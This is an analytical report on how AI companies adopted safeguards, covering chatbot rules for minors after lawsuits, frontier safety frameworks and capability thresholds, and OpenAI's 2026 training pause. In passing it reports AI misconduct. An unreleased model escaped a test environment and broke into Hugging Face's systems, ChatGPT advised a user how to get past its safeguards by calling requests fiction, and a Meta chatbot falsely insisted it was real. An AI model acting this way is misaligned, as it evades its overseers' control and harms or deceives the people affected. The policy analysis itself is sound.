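
| Promise | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| More flexible criteria for telling the police | OpenAI set them out on 28 April and later counted more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026 |
| Direct contact for Canadian police | Altman repeated the promise on 4 March; the April statement does not mention it |
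| Local help for people in distress | The April statement lists local crisis resources as an existing feature |
| Catching banned users who return | The April statement says OpenAI tries to detect new accounts but gives no results |
| Review of cases flagged earlier | The April statement does not mention it |
| Openness about referrals | One quarterly total, published on 30 October; a first full report is due in early 2027 |

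OpenAI counted the 200 referrals itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown, so the figure does not show how many concerned Canada or how many would have met the old criteria.

By 10 April, Canada's AI safety institute could see all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (Karadeglija's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). But in October the company went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). It also fought to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations sealed, but on 3 December a federal judge in California ordered their release on the 8th, apart from passages about weapons and explosives and a few narrow redactions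 (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The conversations should help outsiders judge how clear the warning was in June 2025.

Altman apologised in a letter dated 23 April, 72 days after the shooting. He wrote that he had agreed with the town's mayor and the province's premier, David Eby, that the community needed time to grieve first (Tumbler RidgeLines, 2026). Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient" (CP24, 2026).

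The threatened law has moved more slowly than the company. The government introduced Bill C-34 in June. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026)). According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), a committee planned at least sixteen hours of hearings from mid-November, and the bill leaves dozens of details to later regulations. In early December the bill was still in committee, where a minister cited Tumbler Ridge in its defence (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)).

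Canadian critics disagreed about how the government should have used its leverage. Taylor Owen, a member of the government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of a law to get companies to regulate themselves. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (Osman, 2026) quotes him as saying that regulation "is needed to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it". The law professor Michael Geist (2026) wanted disclosure to come first. He argued that companies should have to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of reports they make to police each year, and that government should set uniform requirements if those standards proved too strict. The dispute bears on whether the commitments last because, according to the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, companies decide for themselves whether to report and face no enforceable consequences when they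 get it wrong.

### Adam Raine and parental controls

Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. On 11 April it ordered OpenAI to plan an age verification system that would keep out children under 13 and teenagers whose parents had not consented. This was the earliest official request resembling the parental controls that OpenAI later introduced, though it called for age checks before access rather than tools for parents to use afterwards.

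Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege in their complaint that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations or alerting anyone. They asked the court to order age verification and parental controls, among other measures. OpenAI has denied responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

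On the day of the suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it said that parental controls would come soon and admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. On 2 September it promised the controls within a month, and on 29 September it released them. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, change the teenager's settings and receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

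Such a system takes time to design, and OpenAI's September announcement described the work as already under way. The suit therefore probably affected when and how prominently OpenAI announced the controls more than its decision to introduce them. Without OpenAI's internal plans, it is impossible to say how much sooner the controls arrived because of the suit. OpenAI also had a separate reason to hurry, since it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose a corporate restructuring. Both wrote to the company on 5 September about the safety of young users.

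Safeguards for people in crisis continued to change, but in smaller steps. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reported that a new version of its model handled such conversations better. In December it added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, ties the update to growing pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots. By the following April the company said it had improved recognition of warning signs across long conversations, eight months after admitting the weakness. These smaller steps fit the gradualist view better than the burst of announcements in August and September does.

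### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after forming an attachment to one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024. Character.AI announced changes the same day, including a prompt to contact a suicide helpline and a notice after an hour of use. It described a separate model for teenagers in December and introduced activity reports for parents in March 2025.

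On 30 April 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Character.AI adopted most of that recommendation six months later, announcing on 29 October that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then.

Several events could have prompted Character.AI's ban. The company announced it 372 days after Garcia's suit and one day after two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions. In between, more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from seven companies, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The California law, in force from 1 January 2026, required protocols for suicidal users and regular reminders to minors to take a break. It did not require a ban, so compliance explains only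 part of what Character.AI did.

How much business each company stood to lose better explains its decision on whether to exclude teenagers. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, while the lawsuits threatened the whole business. OpenAI faced similar suits but kept teenagers on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* argues that nearly nine in ten teenagers on the service use it for learning, skills or productivity in a given week, and that shutting them out would leave them unprepared. That may be a sincere view about education, but a company with more to lose by excluding teenagers would also be expected to argue this.

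### Meta's chatbot guidelines

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The first change therefore came before the public knew of the problem, because Reuters was about to publish.

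Fifteen days later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to engage them in potentially inappropriate romantic talk. It also restricted which of its AI characters teenagers could use. The company called these steps temporary. In October it promised parental controls for the following year, and in January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to all its AI characters.

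The Wall Street Journal reported on 26 April 2025 that Meta employees had already warned that the company was failing to protect minors from sexual conversations. Friction fits this case poorly, because the guidelines had gone through Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams, which had considered the question and written down an answer. Meta could no longer defend that answer once outsiders could read it, and within days a Senate inquiry and a letter from 44 attorneys general added political and legal pressure.

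Three large developers tightened their rules for minors between late August and the end of October 2025. A common shock explains the timing better than imitation does, because the same lawsuits, senators and FTC orders reached all three. Imitation is possible, since Meta's announcement came three days after OpenAI's, but firms copying one another out of uncertainty would have adopted more similar measures. OpenAI added parental controls, Meta restricted the subjects its chatbots could discuss with minors, and Character.AI removed its main feature for them.

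### Grok and sexualised images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, builds its chatbot Grok into his social network X. In August 2025 Grok acquired a "Spicy" mode for making sexual images and videos, and the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC to investigate. The mode stayed. Around the end of December users began asking Grok on a large scale to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Reuters reported the surge on 2 January 2026.

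xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. The British government called this insulting, since it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user. It would also block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

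That last provision is strong evidence for the calculation view, because xAI set part of its limit according to local law, as Meta had done when it verified advertisers in Taiwan and Singapore. The first limit, which restricted the feature to paying users, also supports this view. Enforcement lagged too, and Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still obtained sexualised images in many of their attempts, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

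### Teenagers and weapons, August to October 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. giga.law's *OpenAI Announces 'ChatGPT for Teens' with Safety Protections* describes it as an extension of earlier alerts to parents and limits on sensitive material. No single event clearly prompted the launch. OpenAI had promised in September 2025 to offer teenagers a separate experience, so the launch was probably a late delivery on that promise.

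The next step followed a magazine report and new lawsuits. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. British Columbia filed its suit the same month. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry.

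On 30 October, sixteen days after that suit, OpenAI announced the new limits described in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence. It will not give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, even if their questions look harmless.

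Under the rule on past attacks, users could no longer get answers on that subject by claiming to be writing fiction, so the rule corresponds quite closely to the September report. The attorneys general's suit may have determined the date. But OpenAI had been adding to these safeguards since the spring, and from July it alerted parents when it closed a teenager's account over violence. It also announced the limits on weapons answers for teenagers before they were finished. Bot Mutiny quoted the company as saying it was "working to apply" them, and OpenAI promised only that the new safeguards would start to roll out within a few weeks.

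### Triggers and delays compared

The trigger in each row is the most plausible public event shortly before the announcement.

| Safeguard | Earliest documented request | Trigger | Days to announcement | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parental controls | 11 April 2023, Italian regulator (age checks and parental consent) | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | 0 | 29 September 2025 |
| Meta: limits on chatbot talk with teenagers | Staff warnings, reported 26 April 2025 | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | 15 | In stages from late August 2025 |
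| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | 30 April 2025, Common Sense Media | Senate bill, 28 October 2025 | 1 (372 from Garcia's suit) | By 25 November 2025 |
| xAI: limits on sexualised images of real people | August 2025, consumer groups | Reuters report, 2 January 2026 | 7 for the paywall, 12 for the ban | January 2026, with gaps |
| OpenAI: commitments on police referral | June 2025, its own staff (about one account) | Disclosure of the ban, 20 February 2026 | 6 | Criteria reportedly changed months earlier; other parts undated |
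| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Teens | 11 April 2023, as above (age checks only) | None clear | – | August 2026 |
| OpenAI: limits on weapons and past attacks | None dated for this rule | Suit by eight states, 14 October 2026 | 16 | Due to begin within weeks of 30 October 2026 |

The median interval from trigger to announcement is six and a half days if xAI's paywall counts as its first response. This short interval is weak evidence that the triggers prompted the announcements. If a developer faced a serious lawsuit, exposé or official threat every two weeks, an announcement made on a random day would follow the latest one by seven days on average. OpenAI probably faced such events at least that often in 2025 and 2026.

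Firms' actions between the trigger and the announcement are therefore better evidence than the length of the delay. OpenAI came to its meeting in Ottawa with no changes to offer, and xAI retreated in two stages. Both cases suggest that attention alone was not enough, and that each company moved further when governments increased the pressure. The parental controls and the looser referral criteria suggest instead that an event can bring forward or publicise a change already in preparation.

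### Harms that changed little

All the deaths in this record happened well before the public heard of the chatbot's part in them. Garcia sued almost eight months after her son died, and the Raines sued four and a half months after Adam died. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot, died in November 2023, and her family did not sue until September 2025. A company faces little pressure over a death that stays private, and may not even know of it.

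Publicity does not always produce a change. On the same day as its story on Meta's guidelines, Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with impaired cognition. One of Meta's chatbots had flirted with him, insisted that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell on the way to meet it and died in March 2025. Yet the measures Meta announced two weeks after the reports covered only teenagers. Senators and attorneys general had advocated for children, but confused adults had no comparable advocates. Birkland found a similar lack of advocates for hurricane victims.

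In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's "Spicy" mode had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI kept the mode and did not introduce broader limits on images of real people until January 2026, after there were many more victims and regulators had stepped in.

These examples come from the press, so they leave out harms that nobody reported. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that includes the Tumbler Ridge case, could provide a fairer sample.

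## How AI developers adopted safeguards against severe risks without a disaster

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published plans for preventing biological attacks aided by their models, major cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. No known biological attack has involved help from an AI model. Chatbot rules for minors followed deaths, lawsuits and press reports, but these plans did not follow a comparable disaster, which suggests that firms don't change their policies only in response to shocks.

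### Frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Such a plan is usually called a frontier safety framework. It states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and which safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But Google DeepMind's framework came nearly eight months after Anthropic's, on 17 May 2024. That was four days before a summit in Seoul where governments asked companies for such documents, so Google may have been following Anthropic, preparing for the summit or both.

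At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

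The firms had 265 days to publish their frameworks, and several used nearly all of them. Meta published on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February. Amazon published its framework on 10 February, and xAI released a draft the same day. A firm that picked its date at random would have had about a 3% chance of publishing in those eight days. A deadline can therefore produce late and clustered change without a shock or one firm copying another. A joint deadline also means no firm has to go first.

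Some companies missed the date. The French developer Mistral AI had published no framework by then, and xAI took six months to finalise a draft it had said it would finish within three. Still, the companies kept this promise better than an earlier one. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Publishing a document is easier than handing over an unreleased model, and anyone can check whether a company has published one.

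### Capability thresholds set in advance

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards. The developer first describes a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and then tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place before releasing it.

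In Kingdon's terms, the test result replaces the disaster as the event that draws attention to the problem. By then, staff have already written the proposal and management has approved it. Anthropic called this an "internal forcing function" because the safeguards became a condition of launching a model, which gave staff a reason to finish them.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 all its models were under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards have to withstand sophisticated attackers other than governments. In October 2024 Anthropic described the safeguards it was building for ASL-3, including software that checks prompts and answers as they are written, slower and more thorough checks afterwards, and a procedure for closing loopholes that users discover.

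Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, 219 days after publishing its plans for them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous model had not needed ASL-3, but that the company had started work because it expected that a model soon would. Anthropic had still not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but the same report explains that its policy required the stricter level unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

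OpenAI did much the same for biology. Its *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development too for one that reaches the "Critical" level. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI set out the stronger safeguards it was preparing. Rivals whose models improve at a similar pace would reach similar thresholds at about the same time, so the two firms could have tightened the same kind of safeguard within weeks without one imitating the other.

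### How uncertain tests change the trigger

Thresholds were harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

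Much depends on who bears the burden of proof, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50, each new model scores 10 points higher than the last, and the true score may be up to 15 points above or below the measured score.

| Model | Measured score | Plausible range | Act unless clearly below 50 | Act only if clearly above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5–35 | No | No |
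| 2 | 30 | 15–45 | No | No |
| 3 | 40 | 25–55 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 50 | 35–65 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 60 | 45–75 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 70 | 55–85 | Yes | Yes |

A cautious developer strengthens its safeguards three models earlier than one that waits for proof. Anthropic took the cautious course with Opus 4, but it concedes that its uncertainty gave other companies and governments only a weak reason to act. Persuading them had been one purpose of the thresholds. A disaster would be less ambiguous than a test result, and everyone would learn of it at once, whereas the public learns of a test result only if the company publishes it.

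A company that sets its own safety threshold can also change what crossing it requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. No regulator could object. As *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out on the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, these plans were voluntary and the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

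### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The most disruptive use of a threshold so far came in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

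A security breach was also a cause, along with the threshold. In the preceding weeks, another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let them resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the breach and the Astra results. By then the company had halted one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold.

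OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman said that no single event had been decisive and that the slowdown came from accumulated research findings, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. In the same article, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company had tools that could have detected what the model was doing, but had underestimated the model and had not used them in that test.

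The order of events helps separate the two causes. The first halt directly followed the breach, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. The extra restrictions on Astra followed the threshold, and OpenAI says Astra had no part in the breach. Either cause could partly explain the two-week pause and the delay to the largest run. Pachocki's admission also fits the friction view, because the safeguard existed but nobody had thought the test dangerous enough to need it.

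OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the wider monitoring that the company later began applying to its own models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, though OpenAI was still developing a framework for this documentation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company planned to release Astra with its most advanced cybersecurity functions open only to a limited group at first.

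### What the law added

Legislators also acted before a disaster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and not to punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

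The European Union's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society as a whole. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice.

For companies that already had frameworks, these laws mostly made an existing practice compulsory. Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped shape the laws. The voluntary rules gave legislators a model to copy, although firms sometimes regulate themselves to forestall a law. The laws could change more at companies that had done little. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, signed the European code in 2025. Meta had met the deadline but refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

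SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to weaken its framework quietly. A developer that changes its framework substantially must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. But the law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so a developer can promise less as long as it discloses the change.

### Leaks and outside review

OpenAI changed its exit agreements because of a leak. The agreements had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. This mattered for severe risks because staff are often the first to see them, and the promise kept those who signed from warning others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, had refused to sign.

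Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024, the same week that the two leaders of OpenAI's team for long-term safety resigned. Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' equity. On 22 May, Vox published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back that equity. On 23 May, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would release them from the promise.

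OpenAI dropped the clause six days after the leak, about as fast as companies have responded to public harm from chatbots. No disaster had occurred, but the leak met Birkland's condition that the public and decision makers learn of a problem at the same time. The calculation view explains the speed well, because OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping the clause, while keeping it would have angered current staff and made recruitment harder.

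Companies have since begun to invite some scrutiny. In November 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models, began assessing safeguards from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and publishing the results. OpenAI had promised in August to involve outsiders, so the Hugging Face breach may have helped prompt this too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power in April 2026 to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. No public event seems to have prompted that change.

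### Revisions with no visible trigger

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the growing ability of models, which increasingly face situations that their instructions do not cover. Eight states had sued the company over child safety fifteen days earlier, but such a general reorganisation does not look like a response to that lawsuit. The change was also fairly small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

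Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than get round the rules. Microsoft was not yet using it in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft named no incident as the cause, but the draft appeared within weeks of OpenAI's disclosures about a model that had escaped its test environment, and the draft's rules address that kind of behaviour. Microsoft may have started writing it long before those disclosures, so the timing alone is weak evidence that they prompted it.

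Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Most of the revisions were minor, such as a clearer definition of a threshold or small changes in terminology. The number of revisions fits the view that such policies change gradually, but version 3.0 fits it less well, because it was a comprehensive rewrite that removed the policy's best-known commitment in a single step.

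### Commitments that developers weakened

The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this requirement. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. A revision in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause if it thinks this appropriate.

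Anthropic gave three reasons. It could not tell clearly from its tests when a model had crossed a threshold. American politics had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for future models, such as security against the most capable governments, which the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

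Critics accept that the circumstances were difficult but say the promise was made for such circumstances. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders considered the commitments broken and now expected Anthropic to do little that would interfere with its business. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

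The critics are more convincing about what the promise was worth. Competition was already intense in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would let competitors get ahead. Anthropic has a stronger case against pausing alone, which might hand the lead to less careful developers. It removed the requirement before any model had required a pause.

OpenAI had made its commitments more conditional ten months earlier, in April 2025. Its revised framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment. This provision is close to a written version of Granovetter's reverse bandwagon, in which one firm's retreat lets the next retreat too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) likewise has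 an appendix on commitments related to competitors. So far, one company's retreat has not caused safety commitments to collapse across the industry. OpenAI slowed its training six months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### Cheap and costly safeguards

Firms can change their safety policies without a shock. AI companies published safety frameworks because they had promised to do so by a set date, and they strengthened biological safeguards because their own tests came close to a threshold. Even if those test results count as small shocks, Anthropic's work on its ASL-3 safeguards can't have been a reaction to them, because it began months before the company had a model that might need the safeguards.

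The weaker claim that firms accept large costs only after a shock could still be true. Publishing a framework is cheap, and Anthropic says it could introduce ASL-3 unilaterally "at reasonable costs". Pausing could have been far more expensive, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause without ever having to carry it out. OpenAI did accept what it called "great cost and delays" in August 2026, but only after one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The breach and the Astra results came within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have stopped the training because of the threshold alone.

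## What the explanations predict about safeguards still requested

Any of the five explanations can account for most changes in hindsight. A harder test is to state in advance what each implies about safeguards that AI developers have not yet adopted. This requires a dated list of requests for those safeguards.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) provide the most useful list in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of the experts replied. The survey listed 50 practices, and respondents could skip 20 of them. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt a given practice and 4.6%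 disagreed. A majority supported every practice except notifying competitors before releasing a powerful model.

About half of the respondents (25 people) worked at AI companies, and on average they supported the practices more strongly than the academics and civil society respondents did. Ignorance of the requests therefore can't explain much of the delay since then, though executives may have disagreed with their specialists. Company staff supported pausing the development of dangerous models less than other respondents did, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

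The survey is an imperfect list of requests because its statements were abstract. Someone could agree that companies should commission audits without saying who should do them or what the auditors should see. Experts may also have made some of the requests before the survey. OpenAI, for instance, had already said that it planned to commission audits. The 1,307 days from the end of the survey to 5 December 2026 are therefore the minimum delay for any safeguard still missing.

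### What companies have adopted

The broadest recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and no company scored above C+. The table combines the index with later events. Whistleblower protection was not among the survey's 50 practices, but a respondent proposed it when asked what was missing.

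| Practice | Agreement in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | Adopted at the leading developers, little or nothing at several others |
| Outside audits before release | 98.0% | Partial: some outside testing, almost no independent review |
| Reporting accidents and near misses | 96.1% | Partial: American state laws cover only the gravest incidents |
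| Pausing if a model proves dangerous enough | 92.2% | Four companies weakened their pledges; OpenAI paused some work in August |
| Security that can withstand governments | 88.2% | Unknown, because companies rarely disclose it |
| Treating internal use like public release | 77.8% (of 36 answers) | Mostly not adopted |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Not rated | Partial: two of nine companies publish a policy |

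The "partial" entries can make the companies look better than they should. OpenAI let outsiders test its models before release, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish their findings from that period. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its own published report on each model. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their testers. OpenAI's newer arrangement with four research organisations, which began in November 2026, may prove more independent.

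Incident reporting has a similar gap. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act required the company to disclose it. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that both laws apply only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* noted that Chinese developers were already under binding rules on incident reporting.

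### Which requests look easiest

Past cases suggest that a safeguard is more likely to be adopted if the public can identify victims, advocates have a proposal ready, the cost is low and a law seems likely. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Request | Identifiable victims | Ready proposal | Low cost | Law in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, named employees | Yes | Yes | Partly in force in California |
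| Incident reporting | Sometimes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Outside audits | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Checks before internal use | Hugging Face | Partly | No | Little |
| Security against governments | No | Partly | No | Little |
| Commitment to pause | No | No | No | No |

If these features matter, companies are likely to adopt the requests at the top of the table before those at the bottom. It would be surprising, for example, if a company made a binding commitment to pause before it had a public whistleblowing policy.

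Audits are an example of a safeguard with a proposal ready. A 269-page House bill of 4 June 2026 would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that took its audits and transparency reports from the June text. Nobody could have drafted and negotiated such a bill in two days, so the breach at most helped a proposal that already existed. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another bill that predates the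 disclosure by almost four weeks.

Attention did not quickly lead to a law. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, including one on audits and incident reporting, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Predictions for each request

If cost explains the delays, companies should publish a whistleblower protection policy as soon as silence starts to hurt them, because the protection costs so little. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI published its policy only after media reports on its exit agreements, and that no other company in the index had yet published a full one. By June 2026, only Anthropic had joined it. This slow spread counts against the idea that companies quickly follow a rival, although a rush of policies after Google DeepMind published one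 would support it. If shocks drive change, the next policy will come from a company that the press has just exposed, and a policy published in a quiet period would be evidence against this view. If friction causes the delays, the policy will arrive in a package with other neglected rules, and a series of companies publishing it alone would contradict that. Gradualists would expect Meta and Google DeepMind, which already have parts of such a system, to extend them step by step, and would be wrong if a company went from nothing to a complete policy at once.

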